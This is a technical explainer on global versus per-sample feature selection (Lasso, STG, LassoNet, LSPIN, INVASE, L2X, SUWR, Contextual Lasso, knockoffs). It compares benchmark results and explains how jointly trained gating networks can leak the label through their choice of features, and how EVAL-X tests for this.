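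The zeros come from the kink in the absolute value. Take a single feature, scaled so that the average of x² is 1, and let b be the weight that would fit best without a penalty. Up to a constant, the loss is (w − b)² + λ|w|. Its slope is 2(w − b) + λ for positive w and 2(w − b) − λ for negative w. Suppose λ is 0.6:

1. If b is 1, the slope reaches zero at w = 0.7, which is the Lasso's weight.
2. If b is 0.2, the slope just to the right of zero is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so the loss rises in that direction.
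3. Just to the left of zero the slope is −0.4 − 0.6 = −1, so the loss rises in that direction too. The lowest point is at exactly 0.

In general the weight is sign(b) × max(|b| − λ/2, 0), which is called soft-thresholding. A squared penalty, λw², instead gives b/(1 + λ), which is zero only when b is zero.

| Best weight without a penalty | Lasso | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
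| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.313 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The Lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, here by 0.3 each. Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, point out that this bias tends to help when samples are few or noisy and to hurt otherwise. A common remedy is to refit the model on the selected features without the penalty, or to average the two fits.

Suppose the label is a weighted sum of k features plus noise, all D features are independent and normally distributed, and the true weights are large enough to detect. With a suitable λ, the Lasso then very probably finds exactly those k features once there are more than roughly 2k × ln(D − k) samples, which is about 60 patients for three relevant genes among 20,000. This number grows only logarithmically with D, so the Lasso suits data with many more genes than patients. But if an irrelevant gene is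 correlated closely enough with the relevant ones, the Lasso may select it however many patients there are.

### Neural networks with one shared set

The obvious way to extend the Lasso to a neural network is to put its penalty on the first-layer weights, but ordinary gradient descent then fails to make them exactly zero. Suppose a useless feature has a weight of 0.02, λ is 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step moves the weight by 0.06 in the direction of zero, so it overshoots to −0.04, returns to 0.02, and keeps alternating. Users have to remove the small weights afterwards, using a cutoff they choose.

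*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (STG) avoids the problem through clipped noisy gates, which LSPIN later adopted. STG has no gating network, so every sample gets the same gates. In a test where the output depended linearly on 10 of 64 features, STG needed fewer samples than the Lasso to find all ten, whether the features were independent or mildly correlated. A version of the gates without noise needed more samples than STG but fewer than the Lasso, so both the new penalty and the noise helped.

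A feature list shared by all samples can be short. On breast-cancer survival data with 221 features, most of them gene measurements, a Cox model with STG gates used two features and reached a concordance index of 0.633. A Cox model with the Lasso's penalty used 44 features and reached 0.580, and a random survival forest (many decision trees adapted to survival data) used all 221 and reached 0.626.

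*LassoNet* (Lemhadri and Ruan, 2019) also selects one set of features for all samples. It adds a direct linear link from each input to the output of the network. A feature can enter the hidden layers only if its direct link has a nonzero weight, so removing the link removes the feature from the whole network for every sample. One run of LassoNet produces a series of models from dense to sparse, whereas most methods need a new run for each setting.

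A concrete autoencoder uses the same Gumbel-softmax draws as L2X. However, the scores behind the draws are trainable numbers, whereas in L2X a gating network computes them from the sample. After training, the k highest-scoring choices apply to every sample. ("Concrete" is another name for the Gumbel-softmax distribution.)

In *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) get the Lasso's zeros from a smooth penalty. In the simplest case, D = 2, they write each weight as a product, w = ωγ, and penalize (λ/2)(ω² + γ²). A weight of 4 could be 4 × 1, with a penalty of 8.5λ, or 2 × 2, with a penalty of 4λ. Training favors the split with the smallest penalty, which is always λ|w|, the same as the Lasso's. The penalty on ω and γ has no kink, so ordinary gradient descent works.

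To select inputs, Kolb and colleagues multiply all of a feature's first-layer weights by D − 1 shared factors, called gates, so that the weights vanish together. With D = 3, the penalty on a single weight becomes λ|w|^(2/3). A weight of 8 then has a penalty of 4λ, compared with 8λ under the Lasso, so large weights shrink less. In their tests on six datasets, D = 2 often did worse than LassoNet, while D = 3 and D = 4 did better than LassoNet at almost every number of features. These gates are ordinary weights that stay fixed after training, so the network uses the same features for every sample.

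*GRAFT* deliberately uses the same gates for all patients. Its noise tests added ten random features for every real one in data on 2,232 breast-cancer patients. The concordance index of the full model fell only from 0.673 to 0.669. Without the gates it fell from 0.676 to 0.618, below the 0.631 of a purely linear model. The gates made no difference on the original data, so they helped only by protecting the model against useless features. GRAFT also scored lower than a plain Cox model, 0.730 to 0.764, on an AIDS dataset with only about 92 recorded events.

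### Why one linear model fails on two groups

Yang and colleagues used an example with two equal-sized groups for LLSPIN. In group 1, feature values scatter around 1 and the label is −2x1 + x2 − 0.5x3. In group 2, feature values scatter around −1 and the label is −0.5x3 + x4 − 2x5. The variance is 0.5.

The best single linear model for these data has weights (−1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1), the averages of the two rules. To see why, split the label into two parts:

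1. One part is the averaged rule, −x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.5x3 + 0.5x4 − x5.
2. The other is −x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.5x4 + x5, added in group 1 and subtracted in group 2.
3. Because its sign flips between the groups, the second part has no correlation with any feature over the whole dataset. A linear model therefore can't pick up any of it.

The averaged rule explains 74% of the label's variation and has a mean squared error of 1.25, but it can give the same prediction to samples with quite different labels. It predicts −1.5 for both of the group 1 samples (2, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (0.2, 1, 1, 1, 1.8), whose labels are −3.5 and 0.1. More data would not help, because the rule's weights are already the best for an unlimited sample. The Lasso's penalty would not help either, since it can only shrink the five averaged weights or remove some of them.

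The prediction errors come from linearity. A neural network that uses all five features can tell the groups apart by whether the values are mostly positive, and with enough data it could apply the right rule to each. But no global method, linear or not, could shorten the list, because each of the five features matters in at least one group. Only a method that varies the set between samples can select three features for each. Using fewer features per sample also reduced the amount of data needed, since only LLSPIN learned the rule from ten samples.

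### The Syn1 to Syn6 benchmark

In the six artificial datasets from INVASE's paper, the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^γ). Ellinson and colleagues give the exact formulas for γ:

- Syn1: x1 × x2
- Syn2: x3² + x4² + x5² + x6² − 4
- Syn3: −10 sin(0.2 x7) + |x8| + x9 + e^(−x10) − 2.4
- Syn4: the Syn1 formula if x11 is negative, otherwise the Syn2 formula
- Syn5: the Syn1 formula if x11 is negative, otherwise the Syn3 formula
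- Syn6: the Syn2 formula if x11 is negative, otherwise the Syn3 formula

In Syn1 to Syn3, the same features are relevant for every sample. In Syn4 to Syn6, the switch feature, x11, counts as relevant for every sample.

Ellinson and colleagues trained on 10,000 samples and tested on another 10,000. The table gives the median true positive rate, then the median false discovery rate, over 20 runs, in percent. Hide&Seek is their own gating method, explained in a later section. They told the Lasso, the forest and L2X how many features to pick: two for Syn1, four for Syn2 and Syn3, and five for the rest.

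| Dataset | Lasso | Random forest | L2X | INVASE | Hide&Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 70 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn2 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 | 43 / 57 | 91 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| Syn4 | 58 / 55 | 67 / 40 | 44 / 65 | 90 / 4 | 99 / 4 |
| Syn5 | 56 / 50 | 67 / 40 | 53 / 57 | 83 / 1 | 97 / 3 |
| Syn6 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 53 / 47 | 90 / 9 | 98 / 4 |

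The Lasso fails on Syn1 because a product of two independent features has no linear correlation with either of them. It scores 75% on Syn3 for a similar reason. The terms in x7, x9 and x10 mostly rise or fall steadily, so a linear model can detect them, but it misses |x8|, which is the same for x8 and −x8. These errors come from the Lasso's linearity rather than from global selection, since one set of features is enough in each of Syn1 to Syn3, and the random forest, also a global method, is perfect on all three.

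The forest's true positive rate drops to 60–67% on Syn4 to Syn6 because it selects a single set of features for all samples. If it keeps x3, x4, x5, x6 and x11 for every sample in Syn4, all five are relevant when x11 is positive. When x11 is negative, the relevant features are x1, x2 and x11, so the forest finds one of the three and four of its five picks are wrong. Averaged over the two cases, the true positive rate is 67% and the false discovery rate is 40%, which match the forest's scores.

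Those scores also depend on the limit of five features. On Syn4, a forest that kept x1, x2, x11 and two of the squared features would have found 80% of the relevant features, with a false discovery rate of 40%. With seven features it would have found all of them, with a false discovery rate of 43%. On Syn6, a fixed set of five can find at most 60%, and a set of nine would find everything with a false discovery rate of 44%. A global method can therefore find every relevant feature, but over 40% of its list will be irrelevant for the average sample. INVASE and Hide&Seek keep that figure below 10%.

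L2X chooses features per sample, yet it scored below the forest on all six datasets, including the three with a switch. Choosing per sample helps only if the gating network has learned to choose well.

### Prediction on the switch datasets

Yang and colleagues' smaller versions of the switch datasets also allow a comparison of predictions. Their labels are deterministic, with each set to 1 whenever its probability is above one half. The last column shows their harder dataset with 50 features, and all figures are test accuracies.

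| Method | Syn4 rule | Syn5 rule | Syn6 rule | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 52.0% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 64% |
| Random forest | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 86% |
| LSPIN | 94.0% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 98% |

On the Syn4 rule, a forest beat the Lasso by 36.5 points, and LSPIN beat the forest by 5.5. XGBoost, a stronger global method, came within a point of LSPIN on the same data. Most of LSPIN's lead over the Lasso on these datasets therefore comes from nonlinearity.

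Dropping irrelevant features can still improve prediction a good deal. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) compares a network trained on all 11 features with one trained on only the features that the formula uses for each sample. The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive sample above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

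| Dataset | All 11 features | Only the relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 0.578 | 0.700 |
| Syn2 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| Syn3 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| Syn4 | 0.558 | 0.818 |
| Syn5 | 0.662 | 0.823 |
| Syn6 | 0.692 | 0.902 |

In Syn1 to Syn3, the same features are relevant for every sample, so a perfect global method would get the entire gain. The gains are larger in the datasets where a switch feature determines which other features matter, but a global method could get some of that gain by dropping the two or four features that never matter. The test did not include a network restricted to the best fixed feature set, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on selecting features per sample.

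### Why published tables disagree

A score on this benchmark is comparable only with others from the same table. These are the true positive rates that three groups published for L2X, all with 11 features and 10,000 training samples:

| Dataset | INVASE's paper | Ellinson and colleagues | Oosterhuis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn2 | 100 | 75 | 45 |
| Syn4 | 80 | 44 | 79 |
| Syn5 | 75 | 53 | 72 |
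| Syn6 | 83 | 53 | 80 |

The formulas also vary. In Oosterhuis and colleagues' version of Syn3, the sine term is sin(2 x7), the |x8| term counts double and the constant is missing. The printed formula also lacks the exponential that turns γ into a probability, which is probably a misprint. Differences in the formula can't explain the gap on Syn2, where all three groups used essentially the same rule. Tuning and training time are more likely causes, since researchers usually tune their own method carefully and run the others at settings that may not suit the data. The forest's perfect scores on Syn1 to Syn3 and its drop on the switch datasets are more reliable, because the drop follows from arithmetic.

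### Six small real datasets

On real data nobody knows which features are relevant, so the comparison has to use accuracy. The six small datasets on which LLSPIN beat LSPIN have 2,000 to 5,748 features. The first three in the table are collections of text, although Yang and colleagues call them biomedical. "Shared gates" means STG with a linear prediction.

| Dataset | Lasso | Shared gates | LSPIN | LLSPIN |
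|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASEHOCK (text) | 74.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| RELATHE (text) | 58.7% | 69.9% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| PCMAC (text) | 68.1% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| PBMC (blood cells) | 90.3% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| COLON (tumors) | 81.5% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| TOX-171 (toxicology) | 87.7% | 71.1% | 90.3% | 92.6% |

The Lasso beats LSPIN on the blood-cell and colon data, and on the blood cells it is only 0.1 points behind LLSPIN.

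On two of the three text datasets, BASEHOCK and PCMAC, the shared gates close most or all of the gap between the Lasso and LLSPIN, and on PCMAC they are the best of the four methods. The Lasso apparently does worse there because of its penalty, and choosing features per sample adds little. On RELATHE, LLSPIN leads the shared gates by 12 points, which is the best evidence in the table for choosing per sample. On the toxicology data, LLSPIN leads the shared gates by 21 points but the plain Lasso by only five.

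The comparison also favored local methods. Yang and colleagues tuned nearly every method to use fewer than 50 features. For the Lasso, that limit applies to the whole model and may well have limited its performance on the toxicology data, where it used 49 features. LSPIN's count is the median number of features per sample, and different samples can use different features, so the whole model may use many more than 50. On the toxicology data, LSPIN used a median of one gene per patient, out of 5,748, to distinguish four classes. An accuracy of 90% from a single gene is surprising, and the choice of gene may itself have carried information about the class.

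In the later retest by Jiang and colleagues, the Lasso ranked above both LSPIN and LLSPIN. Whether local selection helps on data this small depends on the dataset and the tuning. A new method should have to beat the Lasso as a baseline.

### A local method that cannot leak, against a global one

If a gating network can pass hidden information through its choice of features, a high score doesn't prove that it chose good ones. SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), the method of Oosterhuis and colleagues, prevents this leak by revealing features step by step and basing each decision only on the values revealed so far. A later section covers the proof. SUWR is therefore a fair test of local selection, because any lead over a global method must come from the features.

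A toy problem from Oosterhuis and colleagues shows how much local selection can gain over global selection. Each sample has ten fair bits in five pairs, and the label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. A local method can reveal one bit of each pair and look at the other only if the first is 1. This takes 1.5 bits per pair on average, or 7.5 in all, and always determines the label. A global method needs all ten, because every bit matters in some samples. They also computed the best possible error for every average number of features, and local selection had far lower error than global selection.

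SUWR also outperformed a concrete autoencoder on two image datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of ten types of clothing, the methods selected patches of 3 × 3 pixels, and SUWR was more accurate with six patches than the autoencoder was with ten. On the MNIST digits, the methods selected single pixels, and SUWR's lead was marginal above about 30 pixels. The larger gain on clothing may not be due to the pictures alone, because the methods selected patches in one test and single pixels in the other.

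REAL-X, which also selects features per image, did worse than the global autoencoder on both datasets. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that the causes are overfitting and the noise REAL-X adds on purpose during training.

### Between one set for everyone and one per sample

Some useful methods fall between global and per-sample selection. If the groups are known in advance, the simplest is to fit a separate Lasso to each. In the two-group example, one Lasso would keep x1, x2 and x3, and the other x3, x4 and x5. But each model would train on half the data, and the two would estimate the weight of x3 separately even though it is −0.5 in both groups.

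The Localized Lasso finds the groups itself. *Localized Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression* (2016) gives every sample *i* its own weights **w**ᵢ and minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − **w**ᵢ · **x**ᵢ)² + λ₁ Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ ‖**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ (|wᵢ₁| + … + |wᵢd|)²

With 100 patients and 50 genes, this means estimating 5,000 weights from 100 labels, which would be unworkable without the λ₁ term. That term penalizes differences between the weights of samples linked in a graph, where rᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. It uses the unsquared distance between the weights, so it has a kink at zero like the Lasso's penalty, and linked samples can end up with exactly the same weights. As λ₁ grows, the samples merge into fewer, larger clusters, each with its own features. If the graph connects all the samples, a large enough λ₁ gives them all the same features.

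*A Bayesian approach to multi-task learning with network lasso* (2021) points out two limits. First, the user must supply the graph or estimate it from the data, and the results depend on how well this is done. Second, every sample keeps at least one nonzero weight, because the λ₂ term squares the sum of the absolute values. Squaring removes the kink where all the weights are zero, so the first feature enters as easily as under an ordinary squared penalty. Once one weight is nonzero, the penalty has a kink at zero for each of the others, so they can be exactly zero.

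The Localized Lasso learns no weights for a patient who was not in the training data, so it has to derive them from those of similar training patients. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason for using a gating network instead. They also report that the Localized Lasso is unsuited to classification and did not converge on their regression tests.

The Contextual Lasso of Thompson and colleagues splits the inputs into context features, such as location, and explanatory features, such as whether a building has an elevator. A neural network reads only the context and outputs one weight for each explanatory feature. The prediction is the weighted sum, so each context has its own small linear model. Like c-STG, the method selects features based on context, but it sets weights to zero with the Lasso's soft-thresholding instead of noisy gates.

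Thompson and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute weights on average over all samples, so some contexts can use more features than others. Suppose the network outputs (3, −1) for one house and (0.5, 2) for another, and the average sum may be at most 2, which makes a total of 4:

1. The absolute values add up to 6.5, so they have to come down by 2.5.
2. Subtracting a common threshold of 0.667 from each, and stopping at zero, brings the total to exactly 4.
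3. The final weights are (2.33, −0.33) and (0, 1.33). The first house uses both features and the second uses one.

After training, the threshold stays fixed, so a new house gets its weights without reference to any other.

In Thompson and colleagues' model of house prices in Beijing, the weights depend on the context, which is longitude and latitude. The elevator feature has zero weight throughout the inner city, where most buildings are older and lack one. A higher floor lowers the price there but mostly doesn't matter farther out. Renovation adds value everywhere, with the largest effect in the inner city. Thompson and colleagues required the weights for elevators and renovation to be zero or positive, so the model could not have given either a negative weight. On these data it predicted better than both the Lasso and a deep neural network.

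The user has to decide which inputs are context. Location and time are natural choices, but the decision is harder with 20,000 genes. In return, when the context is location, the user can draw each weight on a map and check it against local knowledge, which is impossible when all the inputs influence all the gates.

### What per-sample selection costs

A global method that keeps two of 221 features lets a clinic stop collecting the other 219. With a gating network, the clinic must still collect all 221, because the network takes every feature as input. SUWR is an exception because its decisions depend only on features it has already revealed, so the clinic doesn't need to measure the rest.

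LSPIN is also harder to tune than the Lasso. The Lasso has one setting, λ, and standard software computes the solutions for a whole range of values. LSPIN's users set λ, the noise level, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the sizes of two networks. The right λ also varies widely between datasets. Yang and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.01 for the two-group example and used 0.00001 for the version in which one weight changes sign. For the 50-feature dataset they searched only between 1.33 and 1.35, so they must have already known roughly which value would work. Thompson and colleagues, whose loss is also non-convex, start with a simple network and build it up by changing λ in steps, starting each time from the previous solution. This gave them better models and shorter run times.

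The theory behind the Lasso has no equivalent for gating networks. Nothing in the training of INVASE or LSPIN limits how many of the selected features are irrelevant, and a user without an answer key can't measure it. Global selection has a method that does set a limit, called knockoffs:

1. For each feature, create a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no additional information about the label.
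2. Fit any model to the real and fake features together, and score the importance of each.
3. Subtract each fake feature's score from the real one's. For an irrelevant feature, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive.
4. Select the features whose difference is at least t. The number of differences at or below −t is an estimate of how many irrelevant features have slipped in.

If 30 features have a difference of at least t and 2 have a difference of −t or lower, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%. The method uses the smallest t for which the estimate is at or below the user's limit.

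Gimenez and Zou (2019), in *Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees*, extend this to local selection. In their example, a few mutations in the BRCA genes have large effects on breast cancer, and a researcher might want to know which other variants matter among people without those mutations. Running the usual method on only that group's data would leave fewer people from whom to learn how the features vary together, and valid fake copies are hard to generate for a restricted group. Gimenez and Zou instead create the copies from the whole dataset and restrict only the importance scores to that group. The limit on false discoveries is then as reliable as in the global method, though having few people in the group reduces the number of true discoveries.

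Gimenez and Zou's guarantee requires the researcher to know, or model well, the joint distribution of the features, and to choose the regions or let a heuristic algorithm choose them. The guarantee holds separately at a finite number of points that are far apart, so it does not cover a different mask for every patient.

Local knockoff methods also define relevance differently from methods that look for a sufficient subset. A feature is locally irrelevant at a sample if changing it while holding the sample's other features fixed doesn't change the label's probabilities. In the earlier example where the label is the product of two bits, neither bit is relevant at the sample (0, 0) by this definition, although a sufficient subset needs one of them. A local knockoff analysis and a perfect gating network could therefore select different features for the same sample and both be correct.

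## How the choice of features can reveal the answer

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to keep one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its prediction network identified the right digit from that pixel alone in 96.0% of 10,000 test images. A network that received all 784 pixels was right 97.8% of the time. One pixel's brightness is compatible with most of the ten digits, so it can't account for this score. The gating network had classified the digit from the whole image and kept a pixel whose position identified it, and the prediction network had learned which positions went with which digits.

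Jethani and colleagues chose this setting with an ordinary tuning rule. They tried six values of k, from 1 to 200 pixels, and took the smallest one whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the full network's. A user who wants short explanations might well do the same, but with L2X this rule led to an explanation that doesn't show which pixels matter.

### The mask as a code

When a gating network keeps one of an image's 784 pixels, its choice can carry up to 9.6 bits of information, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. The choice can therefore encode the digit if the gating network reads the whole image and the prediction network can detect which pixel it received. Joint training encourages such a code because the shared loss favors any arrangement that lowers the error.

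In L2X, the prediction network can tell that a pixel was kept only if its value is nonzero. Puli and colleagues describe the kept pixels as black background. If black is stored as 0, a kept black pixel looks the same as a removed one, so the positions of the kept pixels could reveal the answer only if black had another value. INVASE passes the mask itself to its prediction network, so any kept feature can act as a signal, even if its value is 0.

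Puli and colleagues give the example of a rule that shows a patient's height when the full record makes pneumonia likely, and the patient's hair color otherwise. Neither feature helps diagnose pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient as accurately as they could from the full record. In Guo and Spiess's terms, the prediction network becomes a sophisticated reader, while the person who receives the explanation is usually a naive one.

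### What the training loss rewards

Jethani and colleagues prove two lemmas about gating and prediction networks that train jointly. Lemma 1 makes three assumptions: the features determine the label without any noise, there are no more classes than features, and the sparsity penalty rises with each feature kept. The solution with the lowest loss then keeps at most one feature per sample. The reasoning is short:

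1. The gating network can work out the class, because the features determine it.
2. It can give each class its own mask. One class gets the empty mask, and each of the others gets a mask with one feature of its own.
3. The prediction network can turn the mask back into the class, so the cross-entropy is zero, the lowest possible value.
4. A solution that keeps two or more features for some samples can't have a lower cross-entropy, and it has a higher penalty.

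With ten equally common digits, this code uses an average of 0.9 pixels per image. Jethani and colleagues saw something similar in BASE-X, a jointly trained method they built for comparison. For some digits, such as 1 and 7, BASE-X kept only a few pixels or none.

The problem remains when labels are noisy, as real labels usually are. Jethani and colleagues extend the lemma by letting each mask stand for a level of probability instead of a class. For example, 11 features have 67 masks with at most two features (one empty, 11 with one feature and 55 with two), which can encode any probability to within 0.8 percentage points. On Syn4 to Syn6, where three or five features are relevant for each sample, such a code would select fewer features than the correct answer.

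The lemma describes the solution with the lowest loss, which gradient descent may not find. INVASE kept exactly the two relevant features of Syn1, although it could have encoded the answer with fewer. L2X has no penalty, but Jethani and colleagues point out that it faces the same problem when the user sets k to the smallest number that preserves accuracy.

Lemma 2 assumes that the label follows a tree in which switch features decide which branch applies, and each branch ends in a formula with its own set of features. These sets may overlap but must not be identical. Under the same kind of penalty, the best solution leaves out the switch features.

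In the café example, hot chocolate matters only on cold days, so if the gating network keeps it, the prediction network can infer that the day was cold. The gating network can then drop the temperature, which lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. In medicine, an explanation could similarly list a heart scan but omit the abnormal troponin level that made the scan relevant. A doctor would then see what the model used but not why it mattered for this patient.

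### How often the switch feature goes missing

Lemma 2 does not apply if both branches use the same features, for example if coffee and iced tea determine profit all year but with different weights. Ellinson and colleagues proved a theorem in 2026 that covers this case. It assumes that the switch feature affects the label only through the range it falls in, such as above or below 20 °C, and that λ is small enough for the intended solution to keep every important feature. The proof builds a better-scoring solution from the intended one:

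1. In the intended solution, the gating network keeps the temperature every day.
2. Change the gating network so that it drops the temperature on warm days.
3. Change the prediction network so that it treats a missing temperature as a warm day.
4. The predictions stay the same, because only the range matters. The penalty falls by λ on every warm day, so the total loss is lower.

The theorem holds for any number of classes and for numerical labels. Its corollary applies the trick to the most common range. For example, if 70% of days are cold, some solution omits the temperature on 70% of days and still has a lower loss than the intended one. In Syn4 to Syn6, the switch feature, x11, is equally likely to be negative or positive, so the corollary gives an omission rate of 50%.

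Ellinson and colleagues stress that this rate is achievable but not guaranteed, because training may not find a solution that achieves it and other solutions may hide the feature more often. In Syn4 to Syn6, the two branches use different features, so by Lemma 2 the networks could drop x11 from every sample.

Over 20 runs on each of these datasets, INVASE identified x11 as important in about 51% of samples and L2X in about 58%. L2X had to keep five of the 11 features, so random selection would have included x11 in 45% of samples, not much less than L2X's 58%.

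INVASE's true positive rates fit the theorem closely. If it dropped x11 from Syn4 samples only when x11 was positive, it would find all three relevant features in half of the samples and four out of five in the rest, or 90% on average. If it dropped x11 from Syn5 samples only when x11 was negative, it would find two out of three in half of the samples and all five in the rest, or 83%. In Syn6, where every sample has five relevant features, either choice gives 90%. INVASE's measured rates were 90%, 83% and 90%, whereas dropping x11 from a random half of the samples would have given 87% on Syn4 and Syn5. Ellinson and colleagues also calculated that INVASE would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features on all three datasets if it had always kept x11, so this omission explains almost all of its shortfall.

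Jethani and colleagues and Oosterhuis and colleagues also measured how often each method kept x11:

| Dataset | INVASE, Jethani and colleagues | INVASE, Oosterhuis and colleagues | L2X, Jethani and colleagues | L2X, Oosterhuis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 41% | 56% | 24% | 57% |
| Syn5 | 47% | 41% | 31% | 51% |

The rate also depends on the data. When Ellinson and colleagues made all the features correlated, INVASE kept x11 in 6% of samples at a correlation of 0.1 and in 84% at 0.9. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference is due to chance. But 6% is far below the 50% that the corollary's trick would give, and close to the 0% that Lemma 2 allows.

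### Definitions of leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues separate leakage into two kinds. Let x_S be the values of the selected features. A method has no *label leakage* if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the method selected S)

for every selection that can occur. Learning that the method chose these features must not change the probability of any label. It has no *feature leakage* if the same is true of the hidden features:

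p(hidden features | x_S) = p(hidden features | x_S, the method selected S)

Their example has two independent fair bits and the label y = x1 + x2. A gating network keeps at most one bit:

| x1 | x2 | y | The prediction network receives | Labels possible from that value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x1 = 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x2 = 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | 0, 1 or 2 |

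All four inputs to the prediction network are different, so it can learn to output the right label every time, even though the mask removes 62.5% of the features. If we know only that x1 = 1, y is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If we also know that the gating network chose to keep x1, y must be 2, which is label leakage. The hidden bit x2 must then be 1, which is feature leakage.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a method has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features in that selection. The gating network in the table breaks this condition. The samples (1, 1) and (1, 0) both have x1 = 1, but the network selects x1 alone for only one of them, so the probability of selecting x1 alone depends on x2.

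Suppose a method must keep exactly one feature per sample, and every combination of feature values can occur. To meet the condition, the probability of keeping x1 may depend only on x1, the probability of keeping x2 only on x2, and so on. If x1 changes and the other features don't, the other probabilities stay the same. All the probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of keeping x1 can't change either. The same is true of every feature, so the method has to choose with the same probabilities for every sample. The images of digits don't contain every combination of pixel values, so the argument doesn't apply exactly, but it suggests that a short explanation tailored to each image will nearly always leak some information.

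Even correct answers to the original problem can leak information. In the earlier example where y = x1 · x2, the smallest sufficient subset is one bit if either bit is 0. Suppose a rule shows x1 whenever x1 is 0, shows x2 if only x2 is 0, and shows both if both are 1. Anyone who knows the rule and sees only x2 = 0 can infer that x1 is 1, so the rule has feature leakage. It has no label leakage, because y is 0 whatever x1 is. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated, but this rule is a counterexample. The rule shows 1.25 bits on average, while a leak-free method that always determines y needs 1.5.

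Puli and colleagues' definition avoids this conflict because it concerns only the label. The indicator E_S is 1 when the method selects S. A method is *encoding* if, for some group of explanations with non-zero probability, y and E_S are dependent given x_S. This is the same as label leakage, so the rule in the last paragraph is not encoding. A method that always selects the same features is never encoding either, because its E_S never varies.

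Puli and colleagues' definition seems better for judging whether the displayed values justify a prediction. The stricter condition matters to readers who also want to know that nothing outside the selection influenced which features were shown.

### Scores that only leakage can explain

Oosterhuis and colleagues used their problem with ten fair bits in five pairs to test for leakage directly. Each bit can be 0, 1 or hidden, so there are 59,049 possible masked samples. The condition allows one probability for each of them, so finding the best leak-free method becomes a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software solves exactly. They used this to closely approximate the lowest squared error that a leak-free method can reach for each average number of features selected.

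They then trained L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet on all 1,024 possible samples, so that every method had complete information. All four had errors below the leak-free limit. TabNet predicted every label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all five pairs. The label has only six possible values, so the choice of a single feature could be enough to encode it.

A method can beat the limit even if its prediction network doesn't read the mask. A leak-free method needs an average of 7.5 bits for perfect predictions. The smallest sufficient subsets average only 6.25 bits, because each pair takes 1.25 on average, and their values determine the label without the mask. A method that predicts perfectly with between 6.25 and 7.5 bits might therefore have only feature leakage. TabNet uses two bits, far below both numbers, so its masks must carry information about the label.

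The experiment used the same samples for training and testing, so it shows what the methods can do with leakage but not whether leakage helps on new data. On a separate test set for Syn4, INVASE (AUROC 0.792) and L2X (0.781) both did worse than a network that received only the relevant features (0.818). Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage mostly adds ways to overfit in that setting. REAL-X's failure on the ten bits is more surprising because it is designed to prevent leakage, as the next section explains.

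### EVAL-X, a judge trained on random masks

Nobody can compute the leak-free limit for real data, so Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator network. During its training, each feature is hidden with probability 1/2, regardless of what the sample contains. The masks then carry no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn to predict from the visible values alone. With enough data and training, it approximates p(y | x_S) for every subset S. The evaluator is then given the samples as masked by the method under test. If it predicts much worse than the method's own prediction network, the masks may have been revealing part of the answer.

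On the handwritten digits, the accuracies were:

| Method | Its own prediction network | EVAL-X judge |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

A judge that answered "1", the most common digit, for every image would also score about 11.4%.

Jethani and colleagues repeated the test on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The methods selected blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own prediction network to 54.0% with the judge, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Guessing would give about 50%. In an evaluation that used no judge network, two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods for 50 of the X-rays and put L2X last, with an average rank of 3.57.

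A low score from the judge does not prove leakage, however. In training, coin flips hide about half of the 784 pixels, so the judge almost never gets fewer than 340, but it is then tested on one pixel or a few dozen. Ellinson and colleagues make the same objection to the prediction network in REAL-X, which also trains on random halves. The finding of leakage in L2X still holds because no single pixel can identify a digit. INVASE's case is less clear. Jethani and colleagues found that it kept much the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that hardly changes can't carry much information. Some of its 43-point drop probably comes from the judge having too little training on small subsets.

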